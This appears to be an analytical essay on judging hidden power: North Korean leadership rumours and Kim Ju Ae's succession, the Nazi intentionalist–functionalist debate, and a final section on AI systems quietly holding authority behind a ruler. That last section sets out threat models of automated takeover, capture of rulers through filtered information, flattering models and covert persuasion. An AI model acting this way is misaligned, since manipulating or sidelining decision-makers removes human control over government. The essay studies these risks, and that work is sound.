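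False reports of deaths have been more common than missed deaths. The table lists some of the best-known false reports, two of them from *Chosun Ilbo*, a large South Korean newspaper.

| Report | First source | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Il Sung shot dead, November 1986 | South Korea's defence ministry, citing loudspeakers at the border | He greeted Mongolia's leader at Pyongyang airport |
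| Hyon Song Wol, a singer, executed, August 2013 | *Chosun Ilbo*, citing unnamed sources in China | State television showed her in May 2014 |
| Ri Yong Gil, army chief of staff, executed, February 2016 | Unnamed South Korean sources | A list of party appointments included him that May |
| Kim Yong Chol, a nuclear negotiator, sent to forced labour, May 2019 | *Chosun Ilbo*, citing an unnamed source | State media showed him at a concert within days |

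The North Korean authorities supplied the correction in every case, when it suited them. This also makes an error rate impossible to calculate. A false report of an execution is exposed when the supposed victim reappears, but a true one usually stays unconfirmed because the regime rarely announces executions as it did Jang's.

An official's disappearance is weak evidence of death, because demotion, illness and re-education look the same from outside. NK News' *Leadership shuffle?* (2020) reported that Ri Man Gon vanished from his post in February 2020, but by August he was giving a speech about coronavirus aid in Kaesong, apparently with a new title.

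### The twenty days in April 2020

On 15 April 2020 Kim Jong Un, for the first time as leader, missed the ceremony for his grandfather's birthday, the most important date in the North Korean calendar. On 20 April Daily NK, a Seoul news site with informants in the North, cited one source as saying that he was recovering from a heart procedure. CNN then reported that the United States was monitoring intelligence that he was in grave danger. Nobody outside could tell whether the American information was independent of the Daily NK report. By 1 May a defector newly elected to South Korea's parliament said he was 99% sure that Kim was dead.

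South Korea's government insisted throughout that it saw nothing unusual, and commercial satellite images partly supported this. They showed that a train, probably Kim's, had arrived at his private station in the coastal resort of Wonsan between 15 and 21 April. The analysts who found it said, correctly, that a parked train proved nothing about his health. On 2 May state media published pictures of him opening a fertiliser factory the day before, and the defector apologised. The NIS told legislators that it had found no sign of heart surgery.

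A dated list of Kim's appearances would have helped more than another anonymous source. He had been out of sight for about three weeks in January and February 2020 and had returned without explanation. By early May, the NIS had counted 17 public appearances that year, compared with an average of 50 by the same point in earlier years. A 20-day absence was therefore much less unusual than it would have been before. Missing the ceremony was still unusual, but avoiding the coronavirus explained it at least as well as surgery.

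Anyone can now build such a list using *Korean Central News Agency (KCNA) articles from Oct. 2008*, a searchable set of just over 85,000 English items that runs to February 2020. However, the set contains only what was online when someone copied the site in that final month, and Mansourov notes that official websites deleted Jang's name in December 2013. A count of Jang's appearances in this archive could therefore be far too low.

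Satellite images have a similar strength and weakness. After Kim Jong Il's death, the head of the NIS told legislators that the leader's train had not been moving when, according to the official account, he died on it during a journey. The images gave a reason to question that account, but only after people knew he had died.

Photographs of party meetings can disprove a rumour. Kim Kyok Sik, a general rumoured to have been purged that August, appears in the pictures of Jang's arrest. But photographs give little warning that an official is about to be dismissed. 38 North's *Political Bureau Meeting Held*, which identifies the leaders row by row, places Ri Man Gon and Pak Thae Dok in the front row of the February 2020 meeting that dismissed them.

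### The challenge to Kim Il Sung

North Korea has not opened its archives, but since the 1990s its former allies have released reports by their diplomats. Historians such as Andrei Lankov and Balázs Szalontai used these Soviet and East European reports to reconstruct the one known attempt by senior officials to restrain Kim Il Sung, the country's founder.

In the summer of 1956, a few months after Khrushchev denounced Stalin, Kim Il Sung was touring the Soviet bloc. Several of his colleagues, mostly Koreans who had lived in China or the Soviet Union, visited the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang and complained about his personality cult and an economic policy that left people hungry. At a Central Committee meeting on 30 August, one of them, Yun Kong Hum, attacked Kim in a speech. Kim had been warned and had prepared the audience, which shouted Yun down. Yun and three others fled to China. In September,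 Anastas Mikoyan and China's Peng Dehuai arrived together and made Kim reinstate his critics, but he purged them once the pressure eased.

The diplomats' reports show that Kim's power was not yet unchallenged, as his propaganda claimed, since colleagues criticised him to his face and foreigners could make him reverse a decision. But his critics had no majority and no troops, and the documents don't support the regime's later charge that foreigners had planned a coup. Torigian, whose doctoral thesis compared Kim with Khrushchev and Deng, explains all three men's victories in the same way and adds that a record as a successful fighter gives a leader a particular advantage. The diplomats' reports are biased, because the critics talked to the Soviet embassy to get its help and so had reason to exaggerate how widespread discontent in the party was.

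### Kim Ju Ae

Kim Jong Un has shown his daughter in public since November 2022, when she was about nine. State media have never printed her name. Foreigners call her Kim Ju Ae because the American basketball player Dennis Rodman said he had held a baby of that name in Pyongyang in 2013.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) has grown steadily more confident that Kim Ju-ae will succeed her father, Kim Jong Un. In April 2026 it judged her the likely heir and said her appearances at military events were meant to make a female leader seem normal (Connor, 2026, in *North Korea*). In September, after state media had shown her driving a tank and shooting, it said she was in effect at the stage of being designated successor, according to the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo. By late October it thought the regime was presenting her as a future military leader with a role in nuclear and missile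 affairs (Jung, 2026, in *N. Korea builds ‘military leader' narrative around Kim Ju-ae*).

Independent analysts draw different conclusions from the same pictures. Daily NK's *Is Kim Ju Ae really North Korea's next leader?* counts 26 documented appearances, 22 of them military, but notes that the report of one visit to an airborne unit did not mention her, which it considers inconsistent with how the regime would treat a formally designated successor. NK Insider's *Kim Ju-ae* points out that she was also absent from the big anniversary parade in October 2025, a month after travelling to Beijing with her father. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, considers her the most likely heir but stresses that she has no title or office. In The Ghana Report's *Could Kim's teen daughter become North Korea's next leader?*, an analyst named Cheong suggests that Kim is introducing her early to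 spare her the rushed succession he had, while Ryu Hyun-woo, a former North Korean diplomat, sees little chance of a woman ruling.

Kim Jong Un's own rise is of limited help as a precedent. He became a general and received a party post in September 2010, before most North Koreans had seen his face. But he was an adult, and nobody would expect a girl of about 13 to hold a party post, even if her father had chosen her. Her lack of a title is therefore weak evidence against the NIS's view for now, and it will become stronger if she still has none at 20. 38 North's *Succession at the Crossroads* (2025) advised intelligence agencies not to treat the matter as settled, partly because Kim could still introduce a son.

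It is not known whether Kim Jong Un has a son. In 2023 a legislator said the NIS had reported that Kim's known daughter has an older brother, but the agency then said it was still checking, according to ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026). On 4 December 2026 it was still checking. It told parliament that Kim also has a younger child of unknown sex, and that the older brother, if there is one, is in no position to succeed Kim (The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter*, 2026). The agency may have good secret grounds for this judgment, but it is confident about the prospects of someone whose existence it can't confirm.

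## How far Hitler directed Nazi policy

Nazi Germany's files opened early, unlike North Korea's, which are still closed. The regime collapsed in May 1945, the Allies captured huge quantities of its papers, and prosecutors questioned many of its surviving officials. Even so, historians argued for decades about whether its policies came mainly from Adolf Hitler's aims or from rivalry and improvisation among the people below him. They all accepted that he led the regime and that it murdered nearly six million Jews.

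Historians who stress Hitler's aims are called intentionalists, and those who stress rivalry and improvisation are called functionalists. Bessel (2003) recalls in *Functionalists vs. Intentionalists* that the British historian Tim Mason named the two sides at a conference at Cumberland Lodge, near Windsor, in May 1979. Mason criticised both in *Intention and explanation*, the essay he published from the conference in 1981. He described a quarrel that had gone on for about eleven years, mostly in book reviews and passing remarks, and had become very bitter. Some historians accused the functionalists of trivialising Nazism, because explaining it by committees and rivalries seemed to leave nobody guilty.

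### Two accounts of one dictatorship

Karl Dietrich Bracher, Eberhard Jäckel and Klaus Hildebrand were the best-known intentionalists. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. From the 1920s Hitler had two fixed aims, to conquer land in eastern Europe and to get rid of the Jews. Jäckel argued that these formed a coherent world view, and Andreas Hillgruber traced Hitler's later policy towards the Soviet Union back to his book *Mein Kampf*.
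2. Hitler had the power to pursue these aims. Bracher thought that rivalry among his subordinates strengthened him, because they needed him to settle their disputes.
3. The regime did what he had said he wanted. It invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and began shooting Jews there almost at once.
4. His intentions are therefore the main explanation. Hildebrand preferred to speak of "Hitlerism" rather than National Socialism.

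The third step is weaker than it looks. In a speech in January 1939, Hitler prophesied that another world war would end in the destruction of the Jews in Europe. The speech is good evidence of his hatred, but it barely helps to show which policy he had in mind, even though it reads like an announcement of genocide. From 1939 to 1941 the regime worked on schemes to expel Europe's Jews, first to the Lublin district of Poland, then to Madagascar and then to Siberia. Many people would have died under any of these schemes, and the American historian Christopher Browning, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2022, points out that Hitler could have claimed any of the three as the fulfilment of his prophecy.

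Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen made the functionalist case:

1. Orderly government broke down. The cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938, and new agencies kept taking over parts of the old ministries' work.
2. Nazi leaders competed for Hitler's favour, and there was no committee in which they could settle their disputes.
3. They could be most radical towards the Jews. In other fields, business or the army would have resisted, and Hitler shielded violent antisemites from prosecution.
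4. Each measure created an emergency that made a more violent one seem necessary. Broszat argued in 1977 that deportation trains filled the ghettos of occupied Poland when there was nowhere further east to send people, and that local officials began killing to make room.
5. Mass murder could therefore develop step by step without a plan. Mommsen called this process "cumulative radicalisation".

Mommsen also described Hitler as in some respects a "weak dictator", who put off decisions, guarded his prestige and was easily swayed by whoever was around him. Mommsen did not think anyone else was in charge, so "weak" does not mean that Hitler was a figurehead. The Independent's *Hans Mommsen* quotes him calling Hitler only "the extreme exponent" of inhuman impulses released when legal and moral barriers collapsed.

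Hitler's working habits are well documented. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, quotes a former adjutant who said that Hitler usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading files, and believed that many problems sorted themselves out if nobody interfered. The adjutant had sometimes got important decisions from him without his asking to see the papers. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, who linked Hitler to the ministries, begged for an appointment because urgent business had been piling up since 4 September. But those were the weeks of the Munich crisis, and Hitler was neglecting his ministries because he cared more about his threatened invasion of Czechoslovakia.

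Another of Mommsen's examples can be read in two ways. In *An Interview With Prof. Hans Mommsen* (Gordon, Morris Reich and Goldberg, 1997), he described how Hans Frank, the governor of occupied Poland, complained to Hitler in 1942 that Himmler, the head of the SS, was taking Jewish workers out of Frank's arms factories. Hitler told Frank to settle it with Himmler. Mommsen saw this as a typical evasion, but it left Himmler's order in force, as Hitler surely knew it would.

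### A signature and a missing order

In the autumn of 1939 Hitler signed a short typed note on his private headed paper, backdated to 1 September, the day the war began. It authorised Philipp Bouhler, who ran Hitler's private chancellery, and Karl Brandt, one of his doctors, to let selected physicians grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients. Hitler had refused to issue a law. By mid-1941 the programme, known as T4, had killed more than 70,000 mentally ill and disabled people. According to the Jewish Historical Institute in Warsaw, the note is the only document on the regime's mass murders that bears his signature.

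Both schools can explain the note. Doctors and officials wanted Hitler's authority before they would kill on this scale, which supports the intentionalist view. But the initiative came partly from below. Historians usually trace the programme to a father who petitioned Hitler to allow the killing of his disabled child, and Bouhler's staff were eager to take on the work.

The halt to T4 is better evidence of Hitler's power. In August 1941, after a Catholic bishop had denounced the killings from the pulpit, Hitler ordered the programme to stop. The gassing of asylum patients in Germany ended, although some institutions kept killing them with drugs and starvation. Hitler could halt a programme that its staff wanted to continue, but he could not stop all the killing his earlier permission had encouraged. Some of the T4 staff then went to Poland, where they helped build death camps.

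Historians have never found a written order from Hitler for the murder of Europe's Jews. After 1990, they hoped newly opened archives in eastern Europe would contain the documents they lacked, but the German historian Peter Longerich said in a lecture that these hopes had been disappointed.

How much this absence matters depends on how often Hitler put such decisions in writing. Kershaw knows of only one major policy document that Hitler composed himself between 1933 and 1945, a 1936 memorandum on preparing the economy for war, and Hitler did not give his economics minister a copy. The SS also destroyed many of its most important files. Suppose, for illustration, that a decision by Hitler had a 10% chance of leaving a signed order that survived the war. Finding no such order would then be 90% likely if he had made the decision and certain if he hadn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which should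 hardly change anyone's mind. The T4 note shows that he sometimes signed, so the chance was not zero, but the secrecy of T4 had failed badly by August 1941, and he had good reason not to sign again.

### Dating the decision for genocide

Without an order, historians have to date the decision from speeches, diaries, letters and the movements of officials. One of the best sources is Himmler's office diary for 1941 and 1942, which turned up in a Soviet archive near Moscow. It records whom he met, hour by hour, but usually gives only a few words on what they discussed.

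Historians broadly agree that German units had no clear order to kill all Soviet Jews when they invaded on 22 June 1941, but that by late summer they were shooting women and children as well as men. They disagree about when the regime decided to kill the rest of Europe's Jews. The three best-known answers come from Browning, Longerich and the German historian Christian Gerlach.

| Historian | Turning point | Main evidence | Main difficulty |
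|---|---|---|---|
| Browning | September–October 1941 | Deportations, plans for death camps and a ban on emigration, all within about five weeks | No document states the decision |
| Gerlach | 12 December 1941 | Hitler's speech to party leaders, and a note by Himmler six days later | Work on one death camp had begun by 1 November |
| Longerich | April–May 1942 | Trains from several countries began to go straight to death camps | The ban on emigration came six months earlier |

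*Initiating the Final Solution* (Browning, 2003) begins with evidence that the fate of deportees was still undecided in late summer 1941. On 2 September Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer who organised deportations in annexed western Poland, complained that he could not plan properly because he did not know what Hitler intended. He asked whether the deportees were to have a tolerable life in the long run or to be "totally eradicated". In mid-September Hitler agreed to deport Germany's Jews. On 13 October Himmler met the SS chief of the Lublin district, and construction of the Belzec death camp began there on 1 November.

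The best evidence for Browning's date is Germany's refusal to let Spain move about 2,000 Jews with Spanish citizenship from France to Spanish Morocco. Spain made the offer in mid-October, and the German Foreign Office favoured it because the policy had been to get Jews out of Europe. On 17 October the office of Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy, refused. It doubted that Spain would guard them and objected that in Morocco they would be too far out of reach of the "basic solution" planned for after the war. The next day Himmler noted that no Jews were to emigrate overseas. If the regime had still wanted only to be rid of the Jews, it would have had little reason to refuse Spain's offer.

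Other parts of Browning's case are less secure. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, testified after the war that Heydrich had told him of Hitler's decision and sent him to the Lublin district, where he saw men sealing huts for use as gas chambers. He remembered the trees in full autumn colour. Gerlach and others think he went later, after work on Belzec had started. Browning replies that Eichmann saw an earlier test site, and that admitting such early knowledge only made his guilt worse. This is a reasonable defence of Eichmann's honesty on this point, but a memory of autumn leaves some twenty years later is weak evidence for a date. Some historians also argue that the first gas chambers at Belzec were too small to kill more than part of the local Jewish population. Browning answers that the regime could have decided on its goal before it knew how to achieve it.

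Gerlach (1998) dates Hitler's decision to exterminate Europe's Jews to December 1941 in *The Wannsee Conference, the Fate of German Jews, and Hitler's Decision*. Hitler declared war on the United States on the 11th and spoke privately to about 50 party leaders on the 12th. Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that those who had started the war "will have to pay for it with their own lives" (translated in *Hitler talks of Jewish annihilation*). After meeting Hitler on the 18th, Himmler wrote: "Jewish question: to be exterminated as partisans." Brayard points out in *To Be Exterminated as Partisans* that it is not clear what this note meant. It might record a decision, or only an agreed excuse for killings already under way.

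Gerlach argues that American entry into the war mattered because it turned a European conflict into the world war of Hitler's prophecy, and because the Jews were no longer useful as hostages to keep the United States out. Browning objects that Hitler had told Goebbels in August, when the United States was still neutral, that the prophecy was coming true. He argues that the December speech settled only that the killing would happen during the war, not after it.

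Longerich thinks that when Heydrich discussed the "final solution" with senior officials at Wannsee, in Berlin, in January 1942, he still planned to deport the Jews further east after the war and let most of them die there. In Longerich's account, Himmler was pressing for faster killing, and the two plans merged in late April and early May, when the two men met seven times. Browning doubts that their aims had conflicted, since Heydrich had sent Eichmann to inspect the preparations for gassing.

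This disagreement is partly about what counts as a decision. Browning looks for the point when the leaders adopted the goal of killing every Jew they could reach, and Longerich for the point when they had settled how, where and when to do it, so both could be right about the events. A late decision is also consistent with a powerful Hitler. Longerich dates the systematic murder of European Jews to the spring of 1942, but his *Hitler's Role in the Persecution of the Jews by the Nazi Regime*, an expert report for a libel case brought by the Holocaust denier David Irving, argues that Hitler had a leading role in it.

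The dispute over Goebbels's diary shows that what a well-placed insider leaves out is much weaker evidence than what he writes down. Broszat used the diary to argue that there was no general decision in 1941. In *A Reply to Martin Broszat Regarding the Origins of the Final Solution*, Browning answered that Himmler and Heydrich had no need to tell Goebbels about their plans, and that he was out of touch with them as late as March 1942. Yet Browning relies on Goebbels for what Hitler said in August 1941. This is consistent, because a diarist can accurately report a conversation he took part in without knowing about decisions made elsewhere.

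### Working towards the Führer

In February 1934 Werner Willikens, a senior official in the agriculture ministry, told an audience that the Führer could hardly order from above everything he meant to achieve. It was therefore everyone's duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. Those who made mistakes would soon notice, and those who got it right might one day find that their work had suddenly become law. The British historian Ian Kershaw built an explanation of the whole regime on this speech. In outline, it works like this:

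1. Hitler announces broad aims, such as removing the Jews or making annexed land German, with few instructions.
2. Officials who want promotion, money or a bigger department propose ways to achieve them.
3. They compete, and the more radical proposal usually looks the more loyal.
4. Hitler approves some of the results, ignores others and occasionally forbids one.
5. Everyone learns from this what he will accept, and the next proposals start from there.

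In annexed Poland, for instance, Hitler asked only that his regional party chiefs be able to report in ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, then competed to be first. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials wanted to consult Hitler, but Greiser thought this unnecessary, because Hitler had recently told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

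A ruler can therefore issue few orders and still have great power, if officials already know roughly what he wants and can gain by supplying it. Counting Hitler's orders would badly underestimate his influence on policy. The idea resembles Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, but that rule mostly describes people who hold back for fear of the ruler, while Kershaw's officials rush ahead in the hope of a reward. Kershaw contrasts Hitler with Stalin, who chaired committees and sent out a stream of letters and directives. An analyst who had learned to recognise power by studying Stalin could easily have thought that Hitler had little.

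"Working towards the Führer" can explain why so many people volunteered, but not the largest steps, because even fanatics waited for orders before taking them. Höppner was as eager to please as anyone, but he still wanted "basic decisions" from above before he would plan for total murder. Willikens's speech is also mixed evidence, because he complained that many officials had simply waited for orders and predicted that they would go on doing so.

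The idea can also cover too much. Kershaw applies it to businessmen who smeared a competitor's ancestry and to people who denounced their neighbours to the secret police over private quarrels. He says they worked towards Hitler indirectly, whatever their motives. But if selfish acts count whenever they happen to help the regime, it is hard to imagine evidence against the idea. Vague aims also let officials present their own ambitions as Hitler's wishes. Hitler might then approve something he would never have thought of, in which case the officials would have influenced him.

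Finally, Hitler intervened more than the theory suggests. Kershaw cites the German historian Dieter Rebentisch, who found that during the war Hitler involved himself in civilian affairs far more than scholars had thought. But he usually did so because one of the few leaders with regular access to him had raised a matter and told him only one side of it. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account of a poorly informed superior, who has the last word but depends on subordinates for the facts. Hitler was more directly involved in military affairs, where he held daily conferences and interfered constantly.

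### What the dispute implies for reading other regimes

In 1997 Mommsen described the conflict between intentionalists and functionalists as vanishing, and by 2003 Bessel thought that most serious historians of Nazi Germany were to some extent both. Historians now generally accept that there was no single decision for genocide, that local officials and Berlin pushed each other on, and that Hitler's approval was essential at important points. They still disagree about the dates. Brayard writes that most historians place Hitler's decision at the end of 1941, probably in December, but in 2022 Browning still defended September and October. *The Wannsee Conference*, a page on the French government site Chemins de mémoire, says that few scholars favour the spring of 1942.

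Historians needed captured files, trials and half a century of research to get this far, partly because the most conspicuous facts about Hitler's rule fit both accounts. Confusion among ministries could mean that he had lost control, or that no ministry was strong enough to resist him. Rare intervention could mean that he was unable to decide, or that he was satisfied with what his officials were doing. An outside observer in 1938 who knew about his late mornings and neglected paperwork could have inferred very little from them about how much power he had.

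Hitler's silences were just as ambiguous, because he could keep quiet in public about something he supported in private. On 10 November 1938, while synagogues were still burning across Germany, he gave a speech to the press and did not mention the pogrom. Mommsen took this as a sign of his ambivalence about the persecution. But Kershaw notes that missing parts of Goebbels's diary, which had come to light by 1992, make Hitler's approval of the most radical measures explicit.

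We learn most from the cases Dahl's test requires, in which Hitler and his subordinates wanted different things. In August 1941 Goebbels and Heydrich both pressed him to start deporting Germany's Jews, but he refused and the deportations did not start. He changed his mind in September, and the first train left within a month. At the Wannsee meeting Heydrich wanted to deport Germans with two Jewish grandparents, and an interior ministry official wanted to sterilise them. Hitler was more cautious than either man and left the policy as it was. Mommsen called such behaviour timid, and he may have been right about Hitler's motives, but the SS still had to accept the result.

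These few cases all concern racial policy, which Hitler cared about more than almost anything else, so they don't show that he could have had his way in other areas, such as farm prices. But they are strong evidence that his subordinates could not do as they liked on racial policy. None of these cases was visible from outside at the time. A foreign analyst in the autumn of 1941 could have learned that the deportations had begun, but not that Hitler had blocked them in August.

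## How a ruler could keep the title while automated systems decide

When Hitler refused to start deporting Germany's Jews in August 1941, the trains did not leave. If automated systems took over real authority, a ruler's refusal would no longer make such a difference. Unlike Salazar, who had lost his office by his last years, the ruler would still hold his, and he would still sign decrees, appoint ministers and appear in public. But when he wanted one outcome and the government's automated systems had selected another, the systems' choice would regularly prevail.

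"Systems" here means software that filters reports, drafts or recommends decisions, or carries them out. It need not have aims of its own. The definition applies Dahl's test to a machine instead of a rival, and it resembles "meaningful human control", a term from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) count human authority as effective only if a person's choice shapes the outcome. If a doctor disputes a computer's diagnosis, for instance, the doctor's correction has to take effect.

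Suppose automated systems in two countries each recommend 1,000 decisions a month, and each country's ruler would have made 980 of them the same way. The first ruler gets his way on 19 of the other 20, and the second on only one. The override rate, the share of recommendations that the responsible human rejects or changes, is therefore 1.9% in the first country and 0.1% in the second. Both rates are low enough to look like rubber-stamping, even though the first ruler has real authority and the second is a figurehead.

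| Arrangement | When the ruler and the systems differ | Who has real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delegation | He seldom looks, but his decision stands when he steps in | The ruler |
| Faithful service | He seldom has reason to object, and his decision stands when he does | The ruler |
| Capture by operators | The systems prevail, and the people who run them can change what they select | The operators |
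| Automated takeover | The systems prevail, and nobody can reliably change what they select | The systems |

Capture by operators is probably the more likely danger for now, because it needs only an ambitious security chief who can change what the software shows the ruler. It could also be hard to recognise. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) warns that AI systems can hide who is in control, since the companies that provide them may keep more influence than they publicly admit.

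### Approving more than anyone can read

In 1380 the first Ming emperor of China abolished the post of prime minister so that all decisions would come to him. No emperor could read everything that arrived, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that the draft in effect became the decision, because the emperor could approve it with a stroke of the brush but had to work out the problem from scratch if he refused it. Niu thinks software that summarises files and drafts replies puts today's officials in the same position.

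The Ming dynasty's Jiajing emperor still kept real authority over a question he cared about under the same system of drafts. In the early 1520s, as a young ruler, he fought his chief grand secretary over which titles to give his own dead father. The secretary retired, and in 1524 the emperor had protesting officials beaten, more than a dozen of whom died.

Volume makes this harder. A ruler with ten hours a day for 20 decisions can give each half an hour, but with 2,000 he has 18 seconds for each. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E falls towards zero. He could instead study 20 chosen at random and approve the rest without studying them. If he would have rejected 10 of the 2,000, his sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, but after 50 such days the chance that he has found at least one is over 99%. Volume therefore hides a single bad decision much better than it hides a pattern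 of them. The check fails if the systems also choose which 20 he sees, or supply the only facts by which he can judge them. Niu describes how eunuchs at the Tang court, who had begun as messengers, gained this kind of power by deciding which reports reached the emperor first.

People check less when a machine is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flying task. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, but those whose aid failed to flag the same events responded correctly to only 59%. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

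Other officials have resisted bad advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave staff who screened reports of child neglect some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the families, which a ruler may lack about his provinces.

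Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its AI agent for carrying out programming tasks in many steps, approved 93% of the actions for which it asked permission. A separate study by the company that February found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is supervising. The comparison with a ruler is limited, because programmers can test code and undo mistakes in ways that aren't possible with a war.

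A lack of visible failures is ambiguous too. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digitized. Such governments may prevent more failures, or they may deal with them without making them public.

### When refusal costs too much

A ruler may know exactly what he dislikes about a decision and still accept it, because he will refuse only if he expects the decision to do more harm than refusing it would. Suppose software takes over the payment of pensions. In the first year, experienced officials could do the work by hand, so overruling the software would delay payments by a week. Ten years later the officials have retired and nobody has trained replacements. If the ruler can overrule the software only by switching it off, he will now accept any decision less harmful than unpaid pensions.

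*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gives this loss of expertise and the money already spent as reasons why governments may struggle to take back what they have delegated. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds competition between states, since a government that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger its security. On this account, people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each saving time or money.

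A ruler can depend on automated systems without losing power to them. Every modern government depends on its power stations, but their engineers do not rule. Whether the ruler still holds power depends on whether he can reject one recommendation and keep the rest of the service, and whether he has a second system or a trained staff to fall back on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation does not by itself disempower humanity if people keep effective decision rights, replacements, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

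### Advice that changes what the ruler wants

If software has persuaded the ruler, Dahl's test has no disagreements between him and the systems to count. A ruler who changes his mind after reading accurate figures is doing his job, but he has been captured if he would have wanted something else had he also heard from sources the systems did not control.

Niu's main worry about advice is flattery. Developers train language models partly on human approval, and the models tend to agree with users even when they are wrong. Niu compares this to Zhao Gao, a Qin dynasty chancellor who presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had called it a deer. The comparison is strained, because Zhao used the lie to control the court, while a flattering model follows its user's opinions. Such a model could leave a ruler badly misinformed, but he would have at least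 as much influence over its advice as it had over him.

Software can also argue against people's views, and experiments suggest it persuades much better openly than by stealth. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a study of 3,160 people, a chatbot quietly argued against the user's position whenever a certain economic policy came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

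This is moderately reassuring, because a ruler who knows that an adviser is arguing with him can ask for a second opinion. But the people in the covert experiment had plenty of other sources of news. Neither experiment tested anything like the situation of a ruler who gets nearly all his information on a subject from one system for years.

### Harari's argument about dictators

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, argues that dictators have particular reason to fear this. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

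1. A dictatorship sends its information to one centre, where one person makes the decisions.
2. In such a state, "whoever controls that person controls the empire".
3. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, and courtiers have often known how to exploit this.
4. An AI adviser could learn to do the same, and the autocrat would have no chance of controlling it.
5. A divided government is harder to capture. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI which manipulated an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

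Harari points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He also says the only thing missing is for leaders to trust the algorithm enough.

Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* gives the example of the emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled what reached him. But Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law had warned Tiberius through a trusted slave. If so, one channel of information outside Sejanus's control was enough to free him.

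Paranoia may also protect a dictator, since a suspicious man is harder to persuade and likes to have his servants watch each other. He could buy systems from several makers and compare their advice, although systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Divided governments could have the same problem, because protection seems to depend more on independent sources of information than on the number of offices. If Congress, the courts and the governors all rely on the same few models for their briefings, they may not check each other as well as Harari expects.

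*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) supports Harari, arguing that authoritarian states cannot punish software and that this will probably make them less secure in the long run. Stalin could not have frightened a program the way he frightened Molotov into voting to expel his own wife from the party. He could have had the program switched off, unless he depended on it too heavily.

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, notes that autocrats with excellent surveillance still rely on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. This would hinder software that issued orders against the ruler's wishes. It would matter less if the software had persuaded the ruler, because the police would then receive a genuine order from him, as usual.

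Rulers also have to keep adjusting the software. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains that any program for predicting threats needs a threshold for flagging people. If the threshold is low, the police hurt many harmless people and provoke a backlash, and if it is high, they miss real enemies. The article describes China alternating between tightening control and suddenly loosening it. If that is right, somebody there is still correcting the software, though the pattern doesn't show who.

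Harari also describes the opposite hypothesis, that AI will strengthen dictatorships because it can process the volume of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Both could be true, because a dictatorship could become stronger against its citizens and rivals while the dictator lost control of it.

### Gradual disempowerment

A broader argument applies to democracies as well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control of their institutions without any sudden seizure of power:

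1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work.
2. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
3. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
4. Trouble in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
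5. Eventually people can no longer influence the outcomes that matter to them.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that even a dictator relies on productive citizens for taxes and on police for security, and the police might refuse to shoot. AI could replace both groups. Politicians might still appear to decide, while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

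The ruler would not necessarily become a figurehead. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials, if the state can control them, will not take bribes, build power bases or defy orders out of conviction. A dictator with such officials could have more real authority than Stalin did, while his subjects had less influence than ever. He would lose power only if that control failed, and whether it would fail is also the main uncertainty in Harari's argument.

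Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as passive. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from English machine-breakers in 1811 to Hollywood writers in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, and suggests that the Chinese Communist Party's grip on society may let it control AI more tightly.

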